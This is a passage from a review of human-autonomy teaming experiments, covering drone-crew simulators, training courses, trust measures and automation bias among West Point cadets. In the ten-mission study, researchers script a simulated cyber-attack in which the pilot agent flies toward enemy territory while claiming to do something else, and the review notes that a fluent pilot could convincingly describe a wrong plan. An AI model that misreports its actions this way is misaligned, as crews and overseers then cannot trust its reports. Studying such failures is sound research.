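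The crews that believed their pilot was synthetic liked it more, gave it more suggestions and reported less workload. But they planned ahead less than the other crews and were less efficient at the targets. Their messaging was also more rigid. In the two crews that Demir and colleagues use as illustrations, determinism (a measure of predictability) was 77.6% with the supposedly synthetic pilot and 46% with the pilot known to be human. More predictable crews tended to be less efficient, and the link was stronger among those who thought the pilot was synthetic.

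Demir and colleagues conclude that merely believing the pilot was a machine made planning harder and left people less able to anticipate their teammates' needs. The result may have another explanation, because members of the ordinary crews signed their consent forms together and saw one another during the experiment, while the supposed machine had to stay out of sight, even during breaks. A pilot whom nobody has met might coordinate less well with the others even if they know he is human. The pilots in both groups had a full command of English, so their language ability cannot explain the difference.

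### A software pilot, a student and an expert

The next experiment used a real software pilot built with ACT-R, a framework for programs that imitate human thinking. It could fly between waypoints, understand and write simple English, and decide whether a message was necessary. It could not understand ambiguous or cryptic messages, which sometimes made it malfunction, so the human crew members had to word theirs carefully.

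Seventy people took part, in 30 crews. The pilot was the software in ten crews, a student in another ten, and an experienced member of the research team in the remaining ten. This expert followed a script that called for asking questions early enough for the others to share information about the next waypoint in good time.

| | Software pilot | Student pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | Lower | Lower | Highest |
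| Target processing efficiency | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Problems overcome | Fewer | Fewer | Most |
| Balance of messages | More pulls than pushes | More pushes than pulls | More pushes than pulls |
| Timing of messages | Rigid | Unstable | In between |

The software did as well as a novice human on two of the three measures of success, a respectable result for its time. However, its crews were slower at the targets than the all-human crews, and they both volunteered less information (push) and requested less (pull). Across the experiment, crews that pushed more information had better situation awareness and performed better. This is a correlation, and causation may run in both directions, since a crew that is ahead of its work has time to volunteer information.

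The expert's script consisted largely of questions, which count as pulls, yet his crewmates pushed more information than they pulled. A well-timed question apparently also reminded them what the pilot would need at the next target. The comparison is imperfect because someone with many hours in the simulator probably also flies better than a student.

Demir and colleagues attribute the expert crews' success partly to their "metastable" timing, which was neither rigid nor erratic. Their example crews had a determinism of 52% with the software, 34% with the student and 47% with the expert. The software crew's figure was high partly because all three members were silent in some minutes. Its rigidity was therefore partly a lack of communication, which is a different problem from keeping to a fixed routine.

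### Ten missions with a pilot that fails

In the ten-mission study, each crew flew four missions on one day and six more one to two weeks later. Demir and colleagues report 20 crews, but later analyses list 22. A hidden experimenter imitated the software pilot. In nearly every mission, the researchers caused one automation failure and one autonomy failure, each at a particular target.

In one automation failure, the photographer's screen stops showing the drone's status, including its altitude and airspeed, so she cannot tell whether the camera settings are right. The crew overcomes the failure if she reports what is missing, or if a colleague notices and sends her the current altitude and airspeed. Every member already knows how to write such a message, so the skill lies in sending it to someone who does not normally need it.

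In one autonomy failure, the pilot flies on to the next waypoint before the photographer has her picture. The screens stay on and the pilot reports no fault, so someone has to notice that the drone is leaving too early, realise that the pilot has not registered that the target is unfinished, and order it back with the command on the cheat sheet, "Go back to H-area." In other autonomy failures, the pilot misinterprets information about a waypoint, and the crew has to keep sending that information until it responds correctly.

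Near the end of the last mission, the researchers simulated a cyber-attack in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory while claiming to do something else. Correcting the pilot did not help, and the crew had to contact an intelligence officer, played by another experimenter.

Crews improved with practice in most respects. They became more efficient at the targets, pushed more information and pulled less, and got better at overcoming automation failures. However, they got worse at overcoming autonomy failures, and most handled the cyber-attack badly. Cohen, Demir and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found that crews overcame about the same proportion of automation and autonomy failures over all the missions, so average figures would hide these opposite trends.

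The decline is surprising, because crews had faced all three kinds of autonomy failure by the end of the fourth mission. They may have given up on a pilot that kept making mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people came to see the pilot as less human and more like a tool. Photographers' trust in it fell between the two days. People also called it "it" or "the synthetic agent" more often in the last mission than in the first, but the overall statistical test of these changes in wording found no reliable effect. The schedule could also explain the decline. Every crew faced the failures in the same order, and the premature departure, which the crew has to catch before the drone has gone far, came up three times on the second day, so the later failures may have been harder to catch.

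In the final mission, one crew sent more messages during every failure and overcame all of them, including the cyber-attack. A weaker crew also sent more messages when a display failed, and coped. But during the autonomy failure its navigator sent none, and its photographer either did not notice the cyber-attack or did not see what his teammates needed.

Determinism was 48% in the stronger crew and 54% in the weaker one. The most successful example crew in each of the three experiments therefore scored between 46% and 48%. These figures cannot support a target for instructors, because each describes a single crew chosen as an illustration. Demir and colleagues call the 48% crew the more rigid of the two, which contradicts their own definition.

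Lematta studied the same crews' willingness to try messages they had never sent before, not counting routine messages about targets. He divided 19 crews into three groups by performance. Most missions contained two problems, and the best group overcame an average of 1.8 per mission and the weakest 1.1. The best group's target efficiency was 904, against 829 for the weakest, a difference equal to 75 extra seconds at every target.

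The best crews sent about 46 new messages per mission and the middle group about 22, which fits the idea that crews find solutions by experimenting. But the weakest crews sent about 36. Some of their new messages may have come from confusion rather than exploration, and the count doesn't distinguish the two. Lematta also used a looser threshold for statistical significance than usual, because he had so few crews. New messages were most common in the early missions and in the last one, when the cyber-attack came, so crews did try something new in unfamiliar situations.

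### Entrainment

Demir and colleagues regard entrainment as one of their most important findings. Entrainment is the process by which the timing and style of one team member's communication change those of the others. In their experiments, the pilot had this influence.

The software pilot could identify what information it needed, but not what its teammates needed or when. It asked the navigator for the next waypoint and seldom offered information unasked. A navigator who works with such a pilot can easily learn to wait for its questions. The photographer, who hears about the drone's altitude only if she asks, gets used to asking and stops expecting others to tell her things in advance. After a few missions the two people may treat each other the same way, so that information arrives when someone asks for it instead of when it would be most useful. In a quiet phase this delays the crew by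 a few seconds, but when a failure goes unnoticed, nobody knows to ask about it.

A 2016 experiment by Chiou and Lee, which Lematta describes, also supports this account. In a simulated hospital-scheduling task, people shared fewer resources with a computer agent that was less cooperative. Lematta suggests that styles of interaction may spread between computer agents and people. The influence can also be good, since crews shared more when they flew with the expert pilot, who asked the right questions.

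The software pilot itself may not have made people volunteer less, because the counts of pushes and pulls cover messages among all three members. A pilot that asks a lot and tells little makes the crew as a whole look passive, even if the people's behavior has not changed. A stronger test would count only messages between the navigator and the photographer.

Instructions may also have discouraged people from volunteering information, whatever the pilot did. The cheat sheets in the ten-mission study advised people not to send the others unnecessary information, because one teammate was synthetic. The crews still volunteered more information as they gained experience, although their pilot kept to the same limited style throughout. So a passive pilot may slow the growth of anticipation without preventing it.

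### Anticipatory pushing and implicit coordination

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, comes closer to the stronger test because it counts pushes separately for each pair of crew members. Thirty crews, who also took part in a study of training methods, flew one mission without failures and four with failures. A hidden experimenter again played the pilot, following a script in which the pilot never volunteered anything.

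The researchers counted only anticipatory pushes, messages that a member sends because he or she expects a teammate to need the information. For example, the photographer makes an anticipatory push when she sees that the pilot's altitude display has gone dark and sends the altitude before the pilot asks. Researchers treat such messages as a sign of implicit coordination, which they usually attribute to a good shared mental model.

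People volunteered more information in the missions with failures than in the one without. The increase was significant for every pair except photographer to pilot, where it narrowly missed significance. The navigator sent the most, mainly to the pilot. People therefore kept volunteering information to a machine that never volunteered any to them, which does not fit a simple account in which they volunteer less because the machine volunteers nothing.

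In the mission without failures, the navigator and the photographer anticipated each other's needs significantly less than they anticipated the machine pilot's. Bhatti and colleagues suspect that this is because the pilot needs information from both people for every target. They also suggest that people took more control of the pilot when it behaved abnormally, perhaps treating it as automation again. If so, a navigator who sends ten unrequested corrections to a faulty pilot is supervising it, and the count of pushes rises even though the teamwork has got worse. People's trust in the pilot fell over the same missions, so anticipatory pushing to a machine is a poor measure of trust in it.

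The mission without failures always came first, so some of the increase may be due to practice, as in the ten-mission study. Every crew had a silent pilot, so the experiment cannot show how much more information people would have volunteered to each other with a talkative one.

### Speech instead of text

Typed chat gives experimenters a complete, timestamped record, and it worked with software that could not understand speech, but it is a strange way for a crew to communicate while operating an aircraft. Cooke and Myers had already compared crews who talked with crews who typed, partly to collect language data for the software pilot.

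Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk?*, tested the effect of a machine that speaks, using a different task that one person performed with one machine. Coloured squares moved towards the centre of a radar-like display, and the participant had to clear them before they reached it or collided. Twenty-four people from a British university, who could not talk back to the machine, each did the task three times, once with a silent machine, once with a machine that sent text messages, and once with one that spoke the same sentences aloud.

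With the voice, participants cleared an average of 13.7 targets a minute, against 13.3 with the silent machine, and they also did better on a measure of how fast they worked. Their scores in points did not differ reliably. Results with text generally fell between those with voice and silence. The voice had a larger effect on how people felt about the machine, raising their ratings of it as a teammate by about a third, while text made no difference. Their workload did not change.

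Bogg and colleagues expected the voice to improve situational awareness. To test this, they paused the task and asked participants about the targets on the screen. Participants left 70% of the questions unanswered, so the researchers decided that the test had failed and drew no conclusion from it.

The size of the benefit depended on how the person and the machine divided the work. Six people worked under each of four arrangements, from full manual control to a machine that did everything unless the person stepped in. Text helped most when the person chose targets and the machine cleared them. When the machine did everything, its messages made no difference, because participants largely left it alone.

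Where the machine also gave advice, its voice affected what participants did. When no target was close to the centre, the machine sometimes recommended going for small, valuable targets and leaving the dangerous ones for later. Participants followed this riskier advice 53% of the time when it came as text and 75% when they heard it. The advice was reasonable in those situations, so the experiment does not show whether people would also follow spoken advice that was wrong. But because the wording was identical in both conditions, crews should not treat their readiness to agree with a machine's voice as a sign that its advice is good.

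These results are provisional. Bogg and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and the figures on advice come from only a few people. They also took ten measurements from each person in each trial and analysed them much as if each came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

### Would a language model remove the problem?

The software pilot in these experiments predates large language models, which would remove some of its problems. A language model can handle abbreviations and misspellings, and it can ask whether the photographer meant H-area or SEL. The crew would not need a cheat sheet or instructions to leave out unnecessary information.

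It is not yet known whether fluent language would also make the crew share information in good time. The older experiments offer only indirect evidence, but they give reasons for caution. When people wrongly believed that their human pilot was a machine, the crew planned less, even though the pilot wrote natural English. The most successful pilot, the expert, kept to a fixed script. He knew what the others would need at the next target and when to raise it, and a small vocabulary was enough for that.

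Demir and colleagues make a similar diagnosis of the software pilot, which could communicate and understood its own task but knew very little about the other two members' tasks and nothing about teamwork. Language models differ from it here too, because a developer can describe every role to them in plain words and instruct them to volunteer information. This might work well, or it might produce a pilot that reports so much that important messages get lost. A high anticipation ratio would not distinguish between these outcomes.

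An experiment could settle much of this by comparing three equally fluent artificial pilots in the same simulator. One would only answer questions, another would volunteer information at fixed points, and the third would ask the expert's questions. If people in one group volunteered more information to each other than people in another, the pilot's habits would have to be the cause, since its fluency would not differ. The researchers would also have to include autonomy failures and record what the pilot does after it confirms an instruction, because a fluent pilot that has misunderstood its task may describe the wrong plan convincingly.

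### Students, hidden pilots and a single task

Of the 70 crews in the three experiments that Demir and colleagues summarise, only ten flew with a working software pilot. The others had a human pilot, though some did not know it. Using a human was sensible because an experimenter can misunderstand a message in the same way for every crew, while a real program might fail differently each time. But this limits the failures to those the researchers thought of. The failures also occur about twice in every 40 minutes, so crews soon learn to expect them. An operator whose drone has behaved well for months would probably be slower to suspect a fault.

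The participants were mostly students, who were paid ten dollars an hour and had about an hour of training. They had no rank, so none of them had to question the drone's course in front of an officer who trusted it, as a corporal might. Trained crews also use standard phrases, which may make a missing message easier to notice. Experiments with students cannot show whether such habits would protect a service crew from a passive pilot or whether the crew would lose those habits.

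All the drone-crew experiments use the same task, in which the pilot needs information from both people at every target. That makes the pilot unusually influential, and a machine with a smaller role, such as one that only sorts images, might affect the others less. To show how widely human-AI teams differ, Hughes and Habli compare this kind of reconnaissance photography with a system that checks faces at the door of a restricted building. They find little in common beyond the presence of an AI. Only seven of the papers they reviewed studied teams of two people and one AI. The findings on entrainment apply most directly to small crews in which everyone depends on the machine for the next step. Anyone applying them to a headquarters staff or a platoon with a supply robot would first have to repeat the experiments there.

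## Laboratory experiments on training mixed crews

In the ten-mission study, practice made crews better at most things but worse at handling a pilot whose own decisions were at fault. Johnson, Demir and colleagues, from the same research group, then tried to prepare people for such a pilot before their first full mission. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021) compares two short courses with ordinary instruction in the same drone simulator. The researchers had little earlier work to build on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that many resources exist for training all-human teams but none are devoted explicitly to teams that include an AI system.

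### Two courses and a control group

Sixty people aged 18 to 33 formed 30 crews, each with a navigator, a photographer and a hidden experimenter posing as a synthetic pilot. Ten crews received each kind of training. Everyone worked through a 30-minute slideshow and flew a 40-minute training mission with a researcher guiding them. They then flew five more 40-minute missions, the first without failures and the others with two each. The session took about seven hours.

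To design the courses, Johnson and colleagues reviewed the three most effective and three least effective crews in an earlier experiment. Crews overcame automation failures when they moved information quickly between workstations, and autonomy failures when they kept working on the pilot. The researchers therefore designed coordination training for automation failures and calibration training for autonomy failures.

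The control group learned the controls, the roles and the routine of information, negotiation and feedback at each target. The slides described the pilot as a computer program with limited language.

In coordination training, the slides also explained which information each teammate could see, and encouraged people to pass on whatever the others needed. The pilot waited only 20 seconds before it sent or requested information about a target, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups' training missions, and it followed up sooner if nobody answered. If a navigator was slow to send the airspeed limits for H-area, the pilot would soon ask for them at each target, and the navigator might begin to send them before being asked. After this single mission, the pilot went back to the slower script.

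In calibration training, the slides warned that the pilot agent was "still in development", that it was prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and that people would have to be persistent with it. When the agent responded late during the training mission, the researcher prompted people to resend their message because the agent "may be experiencing a malfunction". This was meant to set realistic expectations, so that people would notice later faults without losing trust in the agent.

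### Results

The table gives the main results. A *p*-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05.

| Measure | Test across the three groups | Coordination against control | Calibration against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures overcome | χ²(2) = 0.32, *p* = .853 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
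| Autonomy failures overcome | χ²(2) = 6.66, *p* = .036 | More, *p* = .024 | No reported gain |
| Target processing efficiency | F(2, 934) = 3.20, *p* = .041 | Higher, *p* = .007 | *p* = .173 |
| Anticipation ratio | F(2, 30) = 4.73, *p* = .016 | Higher, *p* = .030 | *p* = .517 |
| Trust, one question | F(2, 25) = 6.67, *p* = .005 | *p* = .164 | Higher, *p* = .002 |
| Trust, longer questionnaire | F(2, 25) = 1.64, *p* = .214 | Not compared | Not compared |

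Both predictions about failures were wrong. Coordination training helped crews with autonomy failures but not with the automation failures it was meant to address. Calibration training helped with neither type of failure. As the researchers had expected, coordination-trained crews volunteered more information relative to what they requested. They also photographed targets faster than the control group, but not significantly faster than the calibration group (*p* = .160).

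Participants answered the trust questions after the first and last missions. A single question asked how far they agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Agreement stayed about the same in the calibration group, and by the end it was higher there than in either other group. A longer questionnaire on the pilot's benevolence, ability and integrity showed no significant difference.

Johnson and colleagues interpret the steadier answers as a sign that people's expectations were better calibrated. But the pilot failed on the same schedule for all 30 crews, and the question measured how much people trusted it, not whether they checked it more closely when it was likely to be wrong. The coordination-trained crews ended up trusting it less than the calibration group did and were the ones who improved at overcoming its faults.

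A survey of the field, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), misdescribes the experiment. It says that each crew had three people besides the machine, and that coordination training improved trust but did not improve performance over the control group.

### Why the predictions failed

In one automation failure, the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot. The solution was to ask the navigator to pass them on. Coordination training had taught her to send the usual information sooner, which did not help when she could not reach the pilot directly. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that their training made crews faster at a narrow routine but gave them no practice in finding a new route for information.

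The same routine was more useful in the autonomy failures, two of which required the crew to keep resending information. The researchers proposed that people used to sending information promptly were already doing most of what was required. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

Calibration training may have had little effect because trust made little difference to what people could do. Only the machine pilot could steer the aircraft, so the others had to work through it or give up. A soldier who can take the controls from a robot vehicle has to decide when to trust it, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust could matter more in such cases.

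The training mission may also have taught the wrong part of the skill. The researcher told people that the pilot might be malfunctioning, so they practised repeating a message but not noticing that something was wrong. Repeating a message also could not resolve one of the three autonomy failures, which was the same kind of cyber-attack as in the ten-mission study.

It is also uncertain which part of the coordination training worked. Johnson and colleagues credit entrainment by the quicker pilot, but this group's slides had also told them what their teammates could see and urged them to share it. The experiment changed the slides and the pilot together, so it cannot separate their effects. A further group with the new slides and the slow pilot would have made that possible. This matters because slides are cheap, while a machine that coaches its crew by example requires software that can recognise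 good coordination.

The effect may also have worn off. In *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (2020), a conference paper that appears to describe the same experiment, Johnson and colleagues found that coordination-trained crews volunteered information more often, but that this advantage seemed to shrink over time. The later article found no significant change in the groups' relative anticipation ratios from mission to mission (*p* = .131), but with ten crews in a group, a real change could easily have gone undetected. If people adapt to the machine they fly with, some fading is likely once a quick machine pilot becomes a slow one. Even the effects the article describes as lasting were tested only over a few hours on the same day.

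### How firm the numbers are

Johnson and colleagues compared the three pairs of groups using Fisher's least significant difference, which does not correct for the number of comparisons. They argue that no correction is needed with exactly three groups, because they compare pairs only if the overall test is significant. This argument is sound for a single measure, but it doesn't address the added risk of false positives from testing six.

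A stricter approach multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons. If all three pairs of groups are counted, the gain in efficiency from coordination training remains significant (.007 becomes .021), as does the calibration group's advantage in trust over the control group (.002 becomes .006). The coordination group's anticipation ratio remains significantly higher than the calibration group's (.006 becomes .018) but not the control group's (.030 becomes .090).

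The result on autonomy failures is borderline, with a p-value of .072 when corrected for three comparisons, or .048 when corrected only for the two with the control group. It also rests on only 30 outcomes per group, since each group had ten crews and each crew met three autonomy failures. A few crews doing slightly better or worse could have changed the conclusion. The researchers had predicted this gain for the other course, so it is best treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment.

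Correcting across the six measures as well would be stricter still, because the overall tests would need a *p*-value below about .008 and only the single trust question would pass. That standard is probably too strict, since the measures are related and the researchers had predicted some of the results. The findings on prompt information, faster photographs and recovery from the pilot's errors are also consistent with one another. But the best-supported finding on this standard is a change in people's reported trust in the pilot, with no improvement in their performance.

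A separate problem with the efficiency result is that the test appears to count every target as an independent observation, although targets photographed by the same crew share its strengths and weaknesses. This makes the evidence look stronger than ten crews per group can provide. The article reports an effect size of .07, a medium effect, but the printed test result implies about .007, or less than 1% of the variation. For the anticipation ratio, the printed degrees of freedom fit 33 crews instead of 30, but correcting them only moves the *p*-value from .016 to about .017. The trust figures fit 28 crews, so two crews' answers seem to be missing.

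The small groups also limit what the negative results can show. The researchers chose the number of crews to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, and they concede that the experiment may have had too little power to detect some effects. The groups' results on automation failures were so similar that a large benefit from coordination training is unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

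### Perturbation training

Perturbation training disrupts a crew's usual way of coordinating while its members are still learning, so that they get used to finding another way. This practice teaches the flexibility that coordination training did not. An instructor might block the photographer's messages to the pilot at one target, then withhold the navigator's map at another.

Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, compared three kinds of training with 26 all-human crews in a drone simulator. Some crews received perturbation training, some were cross-trained in each other's roles, and some received procedural training, which repeats a standard method until it becomes routine. Each crew flew nine missions, three of which tested its response to new situations. The perturbation-trained crews significantly outperformed the others in two of these three tests, and the procedurally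 trained crews adapted least well.

Johnson and colleagues compare the new situations in that experiment to the automation failures in their own. That made perturbation training the obvious choice, but they wanted to find out what could be taught mainly through the machine's behaviour. They recommend that future experiments combine perturbation training with their two courses.

Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, also tried the method with a machine partner. They developed a learning program that lets a robot practise several versions of a task with a person and transfer what it has learned to a new version. In experiments with 48 people, teams trained this way reached a high level of performance. The program mainly addresses the robot's difficulty in adapting, since a robot that has practised only one version may be useless in the next.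 The experiments did not test whether the person would notice if the robot began to make bad decisions.

### Cross-training

In cross-training, each member learns the others' duties. A navigator who has spent a mission in the pilot's seat knows from experience when the pilot needs an altitude limit. In Gorman and colleagues' experiment, cross-training increased what members knew about each other's part in the teamwork, and cross-trained crews had the highest average score in one of the three tests. For all-human crews, cross-training is a reasonable but less consistent alternative to perturbation training.

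Researchers at MIT tested cross-training, in which teammates swap roles, with pairs made up of a person and a robot. Each of 36 people first practised a shared task with a robot in a virtual environment. In half of the pairs, the person and robot swapped roles halfway through the session. In the other half, the person trained the robot by a standard method, rewarding it for good actions. The pairs then did the task for real, in their normal roles. According to Assembly's *New Technology Lets People, Robots Work Together*, the person and robot in cross-trained pairs spent 71% more time working simultaneously than those in the other pairs, and the people spent 41% less time waiting.

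Swapping roles trained the robot as well as the person. MIT News reports that after cross-training, the robot's learning program predicted its partner's next action with much less uncertainty. A drone with fixed software would learn nothing from a swap, so a crew could not expect the same gain.

Cross-training teaches people about the machine's role, but they still need another way to learn about its faults. A navigator who takes over from the synthetic pilot learns what information the job requires, but not that the software may attach the photographer's altitude request to the wrong waypoint, because she would never make that mistake herself.

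### Coaching and guided debriefs

In a guided debrief, an instructor takes the crew back through a mission and asks what each member knew, did and expected at key moments. This could work well for autonomy failures, because a replay can show the pilot's message "moving to H-area" beside a track that leads somewhere else. The crew can then work out who had the information to notice the mismatch and what that person should have said.

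That argument still needs a test. Johnson and colleagues did not include a debrief among their courses, and the National Academies committee reviewed only procedural, cross- and perturbation training. The closest tested method is coaching during the task. *Socratic* (2025) describes an AI system that watches a two-person team and intervenes when its members' intentions seem to diverge. In a randomised trial, the system significantly improved the performance of all-human pairs with few interventions. Immediate coaching can prevent an error, but the coach may also notice problems for the team, whereas a team that has only been debriefed has to notice them itself next time.

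### A manual or a practice round

Working with a machine may not, by itself, train people as well as working with other people. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly played the AI member of a team. Teams with the supposed AI gained less from experience than all-human teams, and they did worse mainly on the harder tasks.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested two ways to prepare people to work with an AI teammate. Sixty students and staff at an American university, nearly all keen video game players, each flew one aircraft in a reconnaissance game while a simple rule-based program flew another. They had to identify targets and, at greater risk, the targets' weapons. Twenty people first read a six-page guide to the program's rules, strengths and weaknesses, another twenty had a practice round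 with the program, and the rest had neither.

Average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 with the guide, 1,295 with the practice round and 1,275 for the control group, which had neither. But people who had the guide or the practice round started sending the program after the weapons sooner, which was sensible because its aircraft could take more damage. The control group moved towards the same approach in later rounds, so the training mostly helped people adopt it earlier.

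Many of those who had read the guide left all the dangerous work to the program, which protected their score but made them miss the bonus for finishing early. Eight of them needed a round or two before they could use the guide. Those who had practised were more willing to let the program choose its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration and were worse at explaining how it worked.

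The experiment also bears on Wood's claim that a handler learns to predict a machine by spending time with it. Participants took a short quiz on what the program would do in three situations. The group that practised flying with the program scored 1.84 out of 3, the group that read a guide scored 1.85 and the control group scored 1.50, but the differences were not significant. This is a limited test of Wood's claim, because participants had only one practice round and the quiz covered normal behaviour, not faults. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a guide with structured practice and free experiment.

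Developers can also train the machine to fit the person. *NestRL* (2026) trains a program with partners that are themselves adapting, so that it doesn't come to depend on one partner's habits. In a study with 25 people, the program's deliveries in a cooperative game improved from one episode to the next as it adjusted to its human partner. If this works in military systems, crews might need less training to suit each machine, though they would have to keep up with its changing behaviour.

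### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closest to a recent test with military participants. In 2025, the researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

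On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, background in AI and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials.

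Cadets also responded to a description similar to the warning in calibration training. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in 4.6% when it was "still undergoing testing". The description made little difference to the public. A warning about a machine's reliability can evidently affect decisions when people are free to reject the machine's advice, which Johnson and colleagues' crews could not do.

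Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, which includes lessons on AI, may explain the cadets' advantage, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to the academy and differ from the public in many ways, and AI use became much more widespread in the three years between the surveys. Participants also made their decisions alone, so the task involved none of the messages that a crew must exchange. The academy could test the explanation by giving the AI lessons to a randomly chosen half of a class one term early and repeating the aircraft task before the other half receives them.

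## Experiments on trust and reliance

West Point cadets were free to ignore the AI system's advice, so Kahn and colleagues could count how often they followed it. The evidence about drone crews' trust came from questionnaires. Questionnaires and counts of behavior often give different results because trust and reliance are different.

### Questionnaires, choices and eye movements

Most questionnaires ask people how far they agree with a set of statements and combine the answers into one score. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used seven statements about AI in general, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting". Their experiment also supplied the members of the public with whom Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust score was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59. Yet the cadets changed their answers after advice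 only a little over half as often. (The article gives the rates as 14% and 23% in its tables and as 6.5% and 11.6% in its text.)

Cadets and the public had similar total trust scores but different opinions about AI. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage of people who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree. Cadets were more positive than the public about AI's benefits (88 against 73) but also more worried about its dangers (36 against 16). On whether AI is more accurate than humans, net agreement was 27 among the public and −7 among cadets. Someone deciding whether to accept an aircraft identification mainly needs an opinion about accuracy, but the total score combines that opinion with enthusiasm and worry. The trust score did not predict who followed the advice when it was wrong.

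A questionnaire at the end of a task also misses changes in trust during the task. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, analysed an experiment in which people directed four or eight simulated drones to find and supply the survivors of a tornado. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 about once or twice a minute. Software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes its recommendations switched between good and poor without warning. The poor paths led into no-fly zones or out of the search area.

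The researchers also recorded what people did with each recommendation. They counted accepting a path without reading it as high trust, checking it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it as very low trust. These choices agreed well with the ratings. However, an operator would score as distrustful on this scale even if she did the job properly by checking every path, accepting the good ones and rejecting one that crosses a no-fly zone.

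Gibbs and colleagues wanted to estimate trust from eye movements, without interrupting the operator. They recruited 31 people but used data from only 22, because three had not followed the instructions and the ratings of six others varied too little. Leaving out those six made the analysis possible, but a commander would want to identify an operator who gives the machine the same high rating whatever it recommends. A model built without such people may not recognise them.

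DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, worked on measuring pilots' trust in software as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. The software manoeuvres a fighter in a dogfight while the pilot works on other parts of the battle, and the pilot can take back control at any time. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust*, a trade press article, the first phase modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with what the software could do.

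In a live-flight experiment funded by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, nine pilots supervised an autonomous agent in nine dogfight scenarios while doing a separate mission task. To gauge trust, the researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working mentally. These measures agreed with the pilots' questionnaire answers, but the researchers had not yet worked out whether a given level of trust was too high, too low or about right.

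In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) went on to test an aid that guides the pilot's attention. Pilots did combat tasks during real manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to fly the aircraft. With the aid, the pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. The better performance and lower workload are clear gains, but higher trust is a gain only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

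The meaning of eye movements depends on the setting. Gibbs and colleagues expected people with high trust to look longer at the important parts of the screen, whereas in the cockpit a pilot's frequent looking at the autonomy is read as doubt. Both readings can be right, because the operator needs the screen for her work, while the autonomy is supposed to free the pilot from watching it. A pilot may also check the autonomy more often because the enemy has come closer, even if his trust in the software has not changed.

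### A classifier in clear air and in smoke

An example shows why neither a trust score nor a count of accepted advice is enough. Suppose a classifier that labels vehicles as friendly or hostile is right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% in smoke, and that the two conditions are equally common. The operator, working alone, is right 75% of the time in both.

| Operator's rule | Right in clear air | Right in smoke | Right overall |
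|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never accept | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accept half the time, at random | 82.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| Accept only in smoke | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Accept only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

Always accepting and never accepting the classifier's labels give the same result, so a course that raises or lowers trust equally in all conditions would not help. The last three operators all accept half of the labels and might well report the same level of trust in the classifier, yet their accuracy ranges from 67.5% to 82.5%. An experiment can tell them apart only if it records separately how often people accept the machine's output where it performs well and where it performs poorly.

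The operator will sometimes misjudge the conditions. If she correctly tells clear air from smoke 80% of the time, her overall accuracy falls from 82.5% to 79.5%, and if she can only guess, it falls to 75%. Learning to recognise the conditions in which a machine fails can therefore measurably improve accuracy.

The example also assumes that smoke does not affect the operator. If she is right 85% of the time in clear air and 65% in smoke, she still averages 75% alone, but the best rule gives only 77.5%. A team gains most when the person and the machine have different weaknesses.

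### Automation bias in nine countries

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when an operator accepts the label "hostile" for a friendly truck. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and a hostile truck drives past unexamined. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it would help.

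The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 partly prompted Horowitz and Kahn to survey about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants did the aircraft task that the cadets later repeated, with the same AI and human advisers. They had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail.

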